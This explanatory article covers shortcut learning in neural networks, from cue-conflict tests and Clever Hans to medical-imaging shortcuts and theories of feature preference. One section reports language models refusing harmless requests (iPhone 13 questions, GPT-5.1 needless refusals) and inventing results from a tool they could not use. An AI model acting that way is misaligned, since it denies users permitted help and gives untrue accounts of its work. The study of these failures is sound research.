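# Whether learned models generalise using human-like concepts or spurious features

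## Three things a trained model may have learned, and how tests tell them apart

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. The examples rarely determine which rule the network learns. A network that sorts animal photographs correctly may be responding to the animals, to the scenery that usually surrounds them, or to some regularity in the pixels that no person would notice. Its answers are the same in all three cases as long as new photographs resemble the training photographs, but they can differ when the photographs change. Much of the research on generalisation (how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data) involves making such changes on purpose.

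### How a network learns, and from what

A network consists of simple units stacked in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training begins with more or less random weights. The network turns an example into an output, a formula measures how far that output is from the label people gave the example, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Repeating these steps many times produces the trained model. The procedure has no access to what the labels mean, so any set of weights that reproduces them is good enough.

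A model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, between its input and its output. Trainers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples.

The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples were drawn, together with how often each kind of input occurs. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data and test the model on it. Because the split is random, the test pictures have the same mix of animals, places and lighting as the training pictures, so a good score shows only that the model works on inputs like those it was trained on. Inputs that differ systematically from the training data are out of distribution, such as photographs taken at night when all the training pictures show daylight.

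A feature is any property of an input that a model can detect and use to produce its output, such as the outline of a head or the colour of the lower half of a picture. The intended concept is the human concept that the trainers wanted the output to depend on. A spurious feature correlates with that concept in the training data but isn't part of it. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature, so it works only while the correlation holds.

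### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to tell cows from camels, using photographs in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach because it had reduced its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

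Now make the pattern perfect, so that every cow in training stands on grass and every camel on sand.

| | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|
| **Cow** | In training, with the label "cow" | Not in training. A rule about animals gives "cow", a rule about backgrounds gives "camel" |
| **Camel** | Not in training. A rule about animals gives "camel", a rule about backgrounds gives "cow" | In training, with the label "camel" |

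The training data fill one diagonal of the grid, where the two rules give identical outputs for every picture. The training error is therefore the same for both rules, and a test on held-back pictures from the same two cells cannot separate them. Pictures from the empty cells can separate them, because two features that agreed in training now point to different answers. Researchers call this a cue-conflict test. For a cow on sand, the output "cow" fits the animal and "camel" fits the ground.

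A single picture is weak evidence, so the experimenter collects many from all four cells and grades the model's outputs twice, once with the animal as the right answer and once with the background. A model that follows the animal perfectly scores 100% when graded on the animal and 50% when graded on the background, because the two answers match in half the cells. With L classes, a model that follows one feature perfectly scores 1/L when graded on any other.

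Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) actually ran this experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained three kinds of network on small drawings in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on every combination of these features. The networks scored close to 100% when graded by colour. For two of the three kinds, the score for each of the other features was 33.3%, the score expected from a model that follows colour alone when there are three classes.

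In real collections of photographs, the cells that were empty in the grid usually contain a few pictures. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one set of pictures stand on pasture, and 90% in a second set from another country. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in future as it did in the past, and a correlation whose strength differs between countries is a good candidate. A rule about backgrounds makes some mistakes on such training pictures, though perhaps few enough that the network still learns it.

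Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) had already run something close to the thought experiment in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, where they gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows by the sea, its top five labels included "beach" and "water" but not "cow". These were only three pictures, but they also trained a classifier on images from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those sites and 41% of pictures from nine other sites in the same region, with the same species. Cropping each picture down to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, so the rate was still more than twice as high at the other sites. The classifier relied on something that changed with the site, but the error rates alone are not enough to identify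 it. Cropping leaves some background in the picture and doesn't change the light or the viewing angle. The grid is more informative because somebody has labelled each competing feature and varied it separately.

### Features that nobody labelled

The grid's weakness is that it can test only features the researchers have labelled. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks relied more on ethnicity than on age or gender, but none of the three features accounted for their perfect accuracy on the diagonal. The researchers suspected another cue that they had not labelled.

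Such a cue would be hard to spot in the cow and camel grid. The model has only two possible outputs, so every output in an empty cell counts as evidence that it follows the animal or the background, even if it responds to neither. If the model follows a fine pattern in a cow's coat, that pattern is still there when the cow is on a beach, so the result counts as evidence that the model follows the animal. Separating the outline from the coat requires a new grid that includes cow-shaped pictures with camel texture. Image researchers have run tests of this kind.

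The coat pattern is an example of the third possible outcome, an alien feature, which predicts the answer but which people do not perceive or have a concept for. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Training does not impose that condition on what a model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, accordingly defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, whether or not it has a natural description in human terms. The review adds that researchers have mostly studied concepts that people readily understand, so the shortage of documented alien ones is weak evidence that they are rare.

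Freiesleben illustrates the range with a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. The network could use overall shape, which defines the two classes, or a cue that people also use, such as laces. It could use fine textures that are typical of sweaters but that people do not rely on, or colours and backgrounds that happened to accompany each class in one dataset. Shape is the intended concept, and background is spurious. Texture is closer to the alien end of the range. People can see some of it, but networks also pick up patterns so fine that people can barely see them.

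### Clever Hans and shortcut learning

The problem is older than computers. In 1904 Berlin had a horse called Hans that appeared to read, count and do sums, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery, and experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then reported in *Clever Hans* (1907) that the horse usually failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner could see the number cards, but only 8% of the time when no one but the horse could see them. To test addition, Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered one number into Hans's ear, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 problems right. When they repeated the problems knowing the sums, he got 29 of 31 right.

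Wearing large blinders, Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually found the visual cue. After asking a question, people unknowingly bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, then jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the taps reached the right number. In ordinary performances the right answer and the head movement always coincided, so Pfungst separated the two in a cue-conflict test, more than a century before anyone ran one on a neural network. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap. Hans tapped 14, and 26 trials of this kind gave similar results.

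*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this effect and many failures of neural networks as shortcut learning. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. The paper sorts all possible rules by where they fail. Most do not fit the training data at all. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data from a different distribution, where the intended rule still works.

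Their own demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. A network could sort them by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain three-layer network learned location, and its performance fell to guessing once the researchers controlled for location. A convolutional network could not have learned this rule, because its design makes it respond to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. So the outcome depends on the learner as well as the data. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Some bias is unavoidable because many rules fit any finite set of examples, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued with the invented colour word "grue".

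The paper's most useful warning is against what Geirhos and colleagues call the same strategy assumption, which is that a network that matches people at recognising objects also recognises them the way people do. They describe laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour. This puzzled the experimenters because rats see colour poorly, but the rats were telling the walls apart by the smell of the paint. The paper therefore adapts a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out for animal behaviour in 1903, so that one should not credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain the result.

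This rule concerns the burden of proof, and the paper grants that networks can acquire high-level abilities. The definition of a shortcut is also somewhat loose, because whether a learned rule counts as one depends on which harder tests someone thinks to run and which solution the trainers intended. The models in the paper are long obsolete, but newer models also learn shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models rely on spurious correlations between sentence structure and subject area.

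### Human-like is not the same as correct

People take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe a student who memorises a history book and does very well on a multiple-choice exam, better than a classmate who tried to understand the book. People also recognise objects faster in expected surroundings, although their recognition suffers much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing. Someone who identifies shoes by their laces is using a human cue, but will fail to recognise slippers as shoes.

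An alien feature may predict very well. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful features that people do not use than features that they do. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the 2020 paper, opens with researchers who trained four pigeons to classify breast cancer and got 99% accuracy by combining their answers. The pigeons had presumably not learned a radiologist's concept of a tumour. In medicine, a feature that people do not use might be welcome, since the aim may be to do better than people. In that case, even a close match with human judgement cannot establish whether the feature will keep working in another hospital.

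### Present in the model, but not in use

A researcher with access to a model's internals can look for a feature directly, usually with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the feature off the activations. This does not replace behavioural tests, because a successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature. A probe might read "grass" off the cow model almost without error even if the model bases its answer entirely on the animal. Information about the ground comes in with the pixels and can persist in the activations without affecting the output.

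Freiesleben sets two conditions for part of a model to represent a concept. The part has to become active when the concept is present, and removing or altering that part has to change the role the concept plays in the model's predictions. A probe tests only the first condition. Writers on probes often use "represent" more loosely, for anything a probe can read, and in that sense a model can represent a feature it does not use.

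*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping in other activations there did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count. Probe results can therefore overstate a feature's role or miss a part of the network that matters. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranks a model's internal features separately by how heavily the probe draws on them and by how sensitive the output is to them, then alters each group of features and measures what changes.

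### Why it matters which feature won

A test score is a reason to trust a model in new situations only if what produced the score also works there. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may give identical outputs for the same inputs but compute them differently, one from robust features and the other from brittle correlations. Two cow detectors that both score 99% on pictures of pasture may perform very differently on a beach, and testing them on more pasture will not reveal the difference. Nobody can test a model in every situation it will meet, so trust in it in untested situations has to rest partly on evidence about which features its answers depend on.

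## Shortcuts found in working systems

In the cow and camel example, the researchers know in advance which features compete, but developers who train a model for practical use usually don't. People discovered most of the documented shortcuts because a model did worse in a new setting or made mistakes odd enough that someone investigated.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals that took them

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They kept X-rays from a third, in Indiana, for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.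 The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and only 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861. If you pick one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, about 73% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so a model that recognises the hospital gets those pairs right. Recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the X-rays come from the same one, and within a single hospital the same network had an AUC of only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

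A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. This shows that the X-rays contain information about the hospital, but not that a pneumonia network would use it. To test that, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. In one group, both hospitals had a rate of 5%. In others, one hospital had 9% and the other 1%. Networks trained on the uneven groups did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to X-rays from Indiana. This is the best evidence in the study because little changed between groups except the correlation between hospital and pneumonia. The Indiana scores are less reliable because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

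The hospital does predict pneumonia in these data, but a doctor at Mount Sinai already knows where the patient is and wants information about the patient's lungs.

Researchers built many similar models during the COVID-19 pandemic. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks with excellent scores on X-rays from their training sources did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks relied partly on text markers near the edges of the images. The way researchers had assembled the data encouraged such shortcuts. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), a study from Lombardy, points out that many published models took their non-COVID X-rays from a collection of children aged 1 to 5. A network trained to separate these from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 may do well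 by telling adults from small children.

### Traces of the machine and the camera

A radiologist could notice a text marker or a child's ribcage, but other traces are much harder to see. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. They compared four machines of the same make and model, each with its own quirks, such as broken sensors, a particular noise level or a slightly different laser output.

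The researchers corrected the images from two of the machines to remove as much of this as they could, but networks could still tell the machines apart perfectly (AUC 1.0). Even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, the AUC was 0.98 with all the laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

They then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, and varied how strongly the disease correlated with the machine. At a correlation of 0.5, with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and of images per machine, three quarters of the people scanned on one machine are sick, compared with one quarter on the other. A network trained at this correlation did well on test data with the same correlation or a stronger one, but got steadily worse as the correlation weakened and reversed. A network trained without the correlation performed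 about equally well on every test set. When the correlation was perfect, the diagnosis depended entirely on the machine. The researchers created these correlations by selecting the data, so the study is a warning about future trials that pool data from several clinics, not a report of misdiagnosed patients. Much the same team had earlier reported a shortcut involving patients' sex, in Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*.

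Ordinary photographs carry such traces too. Vision encoders are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. In *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues argue that these encoders pick up traces of the camera and the image processing because both correlate with what is in the picture. According to Sina's *你的相机型号，正在悄悄告诉AI你拍的是什么* (2026), a Chinese summary of the paper, photographs of football tend to be taken with long lenses, and photographs of birds have very different exposure times from photographs of kitchens.

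The summary also describes an experiment in which researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG compression settings to each of 1,000 object categories, then varied the share of pictures that followed the assignment. As that share grew, the trained networks got better at recognising objects in test pictures that followed the same scheme, but their accuracy on normal test pictures hardly changed at first and then fell. Information the researchers hadn't manipulated, such as the camera brand, also became easier to recover from the networks. They had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general.

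Natural correlations between compression and content are far weaker than the strongest ones in this experiment. Sina puts the correlation at 0.047, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the common 1,000-category version of the ImageNet photo collection and at 0.067 for a larger version. The damage to everyday object recognition may therefore be small. Sensitivity to the traces can also be useful, since Stojnić and colleagues found that it partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting AI-generated images.

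Models can also learn shortcuts from unlabelled data, as Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. Developers often build several applications on one such model, and each can inherit its shortcuts.

### Equal scores, different features

Failures on new data revealed the problems with the networks described so far. In a more unsettling case, ordinary testing gave no reason to prefer either of two networks. Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University trained both to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction patterns. According to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026), both networks first trained on everyday photographs, and one also trained on simulated diffraction patterns. Both then trained on the same 250 real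 patterns and reached similarly high accuracy.

Robustness tests and maps of the influential image regions showed that the network whose training data included simulations relied on Bragg reflections, the peaks that a crystal's structure produces, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise. A laboratory that chose between them on test accuracy alone could easily have picked the network that relied on texture and noise.

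D'Amour and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They trained groups of models that differed only in the random seed, which determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The models in a group scored nearly the same on ordinary tests but differed more on harder ones. For networks that grade eye disease from photographs, the differences were larger on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

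The two diffraction networks had different training histories, which a careful developer could have taken into account. When models differ by random seed, the developer has no such information to use. The developer keeps whichever model training produced, and its behaviour on the new camera is partly luck.

### Accidental patterns in language models

A base language model, which only continues text, becomes an assistant through post-training on many separate datasets, each teaching a behaviour such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that these datasets also contain unintended patterns, and that models learn those too.

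Their oddest example comes from Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. When asked whether 5+8=13, it answered that this was incorrect and then gave 5+8=13 as the correct answer. The researchers also tried dozens of ways of asking whether 2+5=7, each 20 times. Haiku answered that the sum was wrong every time for "Does 2+5=7?" and never for "Can 2+5=7?". They found no clear rule for which wordings caused the error.

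They looked for causes in Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which has published all its training data. Their tracing tool first has a language model describe each training prompt and each training response in ten short phrases. Given a bad answer, the tool finds the 1,000 response descriptions closest to the fault and counts the features that the corresponding prompts share. When Tülu 3 produced code that nobody had requested, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from responses to prompts in very formal, elaborate language.

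| Pattern in Tülu 3's training data | Behaviour of the finished model |
|---|---|
| The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times, 85% of them in one coding dataset | Writes code in reply to formally worded questions that have nothing to do with code |
| 220 prompts teach the model that Ai2 made it | Sometimes credits Ai2 with other companies' models |
| About 250 prompts ask when someone invented a thing they did not invent, and the answers reject the premise | Denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod |
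| Several answers refuse to give technical details of the iPhone 13 | Refuses harmless questions about the iPhone 13 |
| In one maths dataset, 23% of prompts contain LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and 65% of answers use an algebra program | Can "use" the program without having access to it, and makes up the results |

Matches like these are only correlations, so Murray and colleagues retrained the model on altered data. The model denied fewer true inventions when the data had fewer of the false-invention prompts or added examples about true inventions, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. This is fairly direct evidence that the 250 prompts, out of some 940,000 examples, caused much of the behaviour.

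They also ran something close to a cue-conflict test, adding a pattern from the training data to problems where it was irrelevant. Adding LaTeX to maths questions raised the use of the algebra program by 50% and lowered accuracy. They also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for one-word answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy fell by 14%. The model Qwen2-7B was nearly as accurate as before, so the rewriting probably hadn't made the questions harder.

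All three sizes of Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, learned the patterns the researchers measured, and the smallest did so most consistently. Later training stages, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some of these patterns and weakened others but generally did not remove them.

The evidence is weaker for Claude, GPT-5.1 and the other commercial models in the study. The researchers could demonstrate the strange behaviour but could not trace it to training data, so the explanation is a plausible extrapolation from Tülu 3. Murray and colleagues also point out a difference from the X-ray cases. A patient either has pneumonia or does not, whereas post-training data contain examples of refusing or contradicting the user but rarely specify where that behaviour should stop. The model has to infer that limit, and a turn of phrase may be the easiest cue to use.

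### How common are shortcuts?

Case reports are good evidence that shortcuts occur and that a model can pass standard tests while relying on one, but they cannot show how common shortcuts are. Researchers are much more likely to write a paper about a network that failed in an interesting way than about one that worked as intended, which makes shortcuts look more common than they are. Unnoticed shortcuts go unreported, which has the opposite effect.

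Murray and colleagues used a second tool that writes prompts, keeps the ones that provoke a given failure and builds new prompts from their features. When it searched for needless refusals, all 75 of the final prompts for GPT-5.1 produced one, against 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how well the search found failures, not how often the models refuse harmless requests in general. When the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, the failures typically recurred in tens of percent of the answers.

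Researchers can also check a dataset before training a model on it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that looks for properties of a dataset that could become shortcuts. In a collection of medical images, the greatest risks were image height, image width and year of collection. An audit like this does not depend on a published failure, but it cannot show whether a model will use the shortcuts it finds. The same article mentions a skin-cancer model that had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant lesions and gave 40% more false alarms when marks were present.

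Good results in practice also leave open which features a system uses. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. This is strong evidence that the system helps in Swedish screening, whatever features it uses, but a clinic with different scanners or patients would still want to know which ones they are.

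## Theories of which features a learner prefers

The pneumonia networks could have learned what the disease looks like, but they partly learned which hospital took the image. Case reports don't explain why training favours one feature over another. Most theories address which of a given set of competing features a network will learn. Others address whether the features a capable model learns will correspond to human concepts at all.

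### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the underlying puzzle in 1946. The invented word "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the same observations support two different predictions about emeralds in 2031. Goodman argued that preferring "green" because it is simpler depends on the vocabulary. To English speakers, "grue" seems more complicated because its definition includes an arbitrary date. A second invented word, "bleen", means blue until 2030 and green from then on. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would find "green" contrived, because to them it means grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

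Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, apply the puzzle to image classifiers. Suppose a network is trained to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. One rule is to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another is to do the same when the pixel is red but swap the answers when it is yellow. Both rules fit all the training data, and a network can represent the second almost as easily as the first. Nobody expects a real network to learn the second rule, but adding more photographs with a red top-left pixel would not rule it out, so the learner's inductive bias has to.

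### A calculation with two features

Even one of the simplest trainable classifiers has such a bias, although nobody programs it in. Suppose each input has two features, and every training input is either (3, 1) with the label +1 or (−3, −1) with the label −1. The sign of either feature gives the label without error, and the features differ only in that the first is three times as large in magnitude.

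Logistic regression multiplies the features by two weights, w₁ and w₂, adds the products and predicts +1 if the total is positive. The margin m is this total multiplied by the label, so a large positive margin means a confident correct answer. In this dataset m = 3w₁ + w₂ for every example. Training reduces the loss log(1 + e^(−m)), and each step of gradient descent adds the following to the weights:

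step size × 1/(1 + e^m) × (3, 1)

The middle factor shrinks as the margin grows, but it is the same for both weights. Each step therefore adds a multiple of (3, 1), so weights that start at zero stay in a 3 to 1 ratio throughout training.

In the conflict input (3, −1), the first feature points to +1 and the second to −1. Up to a common scale, the first contributes 3 × 3 = 9 and the second 1 × (−1) = −1. The total is 8, so the model follows the first feature, although both predicted the training labels perfectly. A feature's size affects both its weight and its input value, so cancelling one feature of size 3 would take nine features of size 1, all pointing the other way.

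The result depends on the units. Recording the second feature in units a tenth as large would change its value from 1 to 10, and it would then outweigh the first feature by 100 to 9. As with Goodman's colour words, the choice of description determines how the learner extrapolates.

### Simple features and starved ones

Networks with several layers can also learn features that need more than one straight cut to separate the classes. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule about colour is simple but fails on polar bears, while a rule about shape is complicated but almost always works. They measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all the positive examples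 lie on one side, and four if the two classes alternate in five bands along a line.

The researchers generated data with one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, five-band features, each sufficient on its own for perfect accuracy. They then shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which destroys its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

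The same thing happened with pictures that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when there was no digit.

Simplicity bias can hurt accuracy even on ordinary test data, although it often gets credit for the success of neural networks because a simple rule is less likely to overfit. Shah and colleagues showed this by making the simple feature correct only 95% of the time and the complex features, this time with seven bands, always correct. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings did not improve the score.

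The researchers designed their data to produce these extreme results. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias, but only for networks with one hidden layer. It is a hypothesis that spurious features in real photographs are usually the simple ones. This is plausible for a text marker on an X-ray but much less obvious for a particular scanner's noise pattern.

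Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for this kind of neglect. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) extend it to any feature that the network learns faster than the others. In the calculation above, the factor 1/(1 + e^m) scales each example's effect on the weights. At the start of training, the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once the fast feature has raised an example's margin to 5, the factor is about 0.007, so the example's effect on the weights is roughly 75 times smaller. This leaves very little error from which the network could learn the second feature, however reliable that feature is.

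In their demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points in a plane. At first no straight line could separate the groups, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

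This suggests that a few training examples on which the shortcut fails could make a large difference, because their errors stay large and keep changing the weights. But such examples may not be enough. In the 95% experiment of Shah and colleagues, the networks fitted 98% to 99.9% of their training examples while relying on a feature that was right for 95%. They had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning the better feature.

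### Predictivity and availability

Saying that networks prefer "easy" features is circular if the only evidence that a feature is easy is that the network learned it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, avoided this by measuring ease before training. They trained linear probes on the activations of networks with random weights, using pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, then shape, then texture. They then trained networks on labels that two features predicted equally well. The order was the same afterwards, with colour much easier to decode than shape, and shape much easier than texture. The less decodable feature in a pair was sometimes harder to decode than before training. Scimeca and colleagues also found that networks favoured colour.

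In another experiment, the input was a string of zeros and ones with an easy feature that one layer can extract and a harder one that requires checking whether two values differ. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but in some cases the easy feature suppressed it despite being less reliable. These results come from probes, so they are only indirect evidence of what the networks' answers depend on.

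In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) name two competing properties of a feature: predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They measure a network's shortcut bias as how much more the trained network relies on the more available feature than the statistically best classifier would.

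One study trained networks on artificial data in which the core feature was right 90% of the time. The networks were still clearly biased towards a shortcut feature that was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, and deeper networks were more biased. In a similar test, the pictures contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each partly predicted the label. A standard image network favoured the shape that covered more of the picture, even when it was the less reliable one. Networks may therefore rely on backgrounds partly because they fill so many pixels. The study also tested this on Waterbirds, a set of more natural pictures that show land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. Removing the background's colour, or patches of the background, made the networks more accurate on birds in the wrong surroundings.

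Linear models had little or no shortcut bias in their results, which seems to contradict the calculation with (3, 1), since that also uses a linear model. In the calculation, however, both features predict the label perfectly, so countless combinations of weights fit equally well, and the path training takes from zero weights determines which one the model learns. In their data, each feature is sometimes wrong, so the errors determine how much weight each should get, and a linear model trained to the end can offset a feature's larger size with a smaller weight. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer did not fully make this correction.

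Hermann and colleagues also analyse very wide two-layer networks mathematically. When these networks use the common type of unit that turns negative numbers into zero, their reliance on a feature depends on the product of the feature's size and the distance between the two classes' average values on it. If two features are equally predictive, the larger one always has more influence, but a small feature can have more influence than a large one if it is predictive enough. They call shortcut bias an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks. This claim is stronger than their proof supports, because the proof covers one simple design and relies on several approximations.

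Availability is also hard to measure independently of how well a feature predicts the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), which studies the patterns that wide networks learn fastest, found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. In the Waterbirds dataset, most of the birds were land birds, and this imbalance acted as a shortcut of its own. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another. For now, availability is best understood as a name for several things that make a feature easy to learn, including size, repetition and a simple relation to the input.

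The preference can also change during training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) found that a network trained on coloured digits picked up the colour quickly, and that the digit became dominant only later. Random noise in the pictures strengthened the reliance on colour, while smaller batches (fewer examples per weight update) weakened it. The paper's theory treats each training example as a player that reinforces one of two parts of the network. It implies that updating on all the data at once favours the shortcut, while updating on small random batches favours the core feature.

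The theory assumes that part of the network is already devoted to the core feature. This may be why it fits poorly with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks kept relying on the noisy feature in every setting tested, including different batch sizes.

### A theorem about sparse rules

None of these accounts guarantees that a rule will keep working when the data change. Aaronson and colleagues prove a result of that kind. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n features in the input. Let f be the true rule and h any rule that fits all the training examples, both k-sparse and both from a class whose flexibility is d. (Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that rules on k features can label in every possible way.) Suppose the number of training examples is at least

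C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

where C is a constant. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every such h has an error of at most ε on any test distribution in which the features used by f or h occur in the same combinations, and with the same frequencies, as in training. All other features may change in any way. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, thousands of irrelevant features add little to the number of examples required.

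A second version allows the frequencies to differ. It requires only that any combination of the relevant features that is reasonably common in the test was not too rare in training. The guarantee therefore rests on three assumptions:

- The input comes divided into distinguished features.
- The true rule and the learned rule both use few of them.
- Training and test data overlap on the features that either rule uses.

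Sparsity, which limits how many features a learner can use, rules out grue. Suppose the two features are the date and whether a stone is an emerald or a sapphire. "Emeralds are green" uses only the stone type, while "emeralds are grue" also uses the date, so a learner restricted to one feature cannot learn that emeralds are grue. The same argument applies to the yellow pixel.

In the cows and camels example, however, the rule about animals and the rule about backgrounds each use one feature, so they are equally sparse. If the network has learned the background rule, the theorem's guarantee holds only when the combinations of animal and background are similar in training and test, and a cow on sand breaks that condition. The theorem therefore excludes contrived rules that add an irrelevant condition to the right one, but not ordinary shortcuts such as the background rule.

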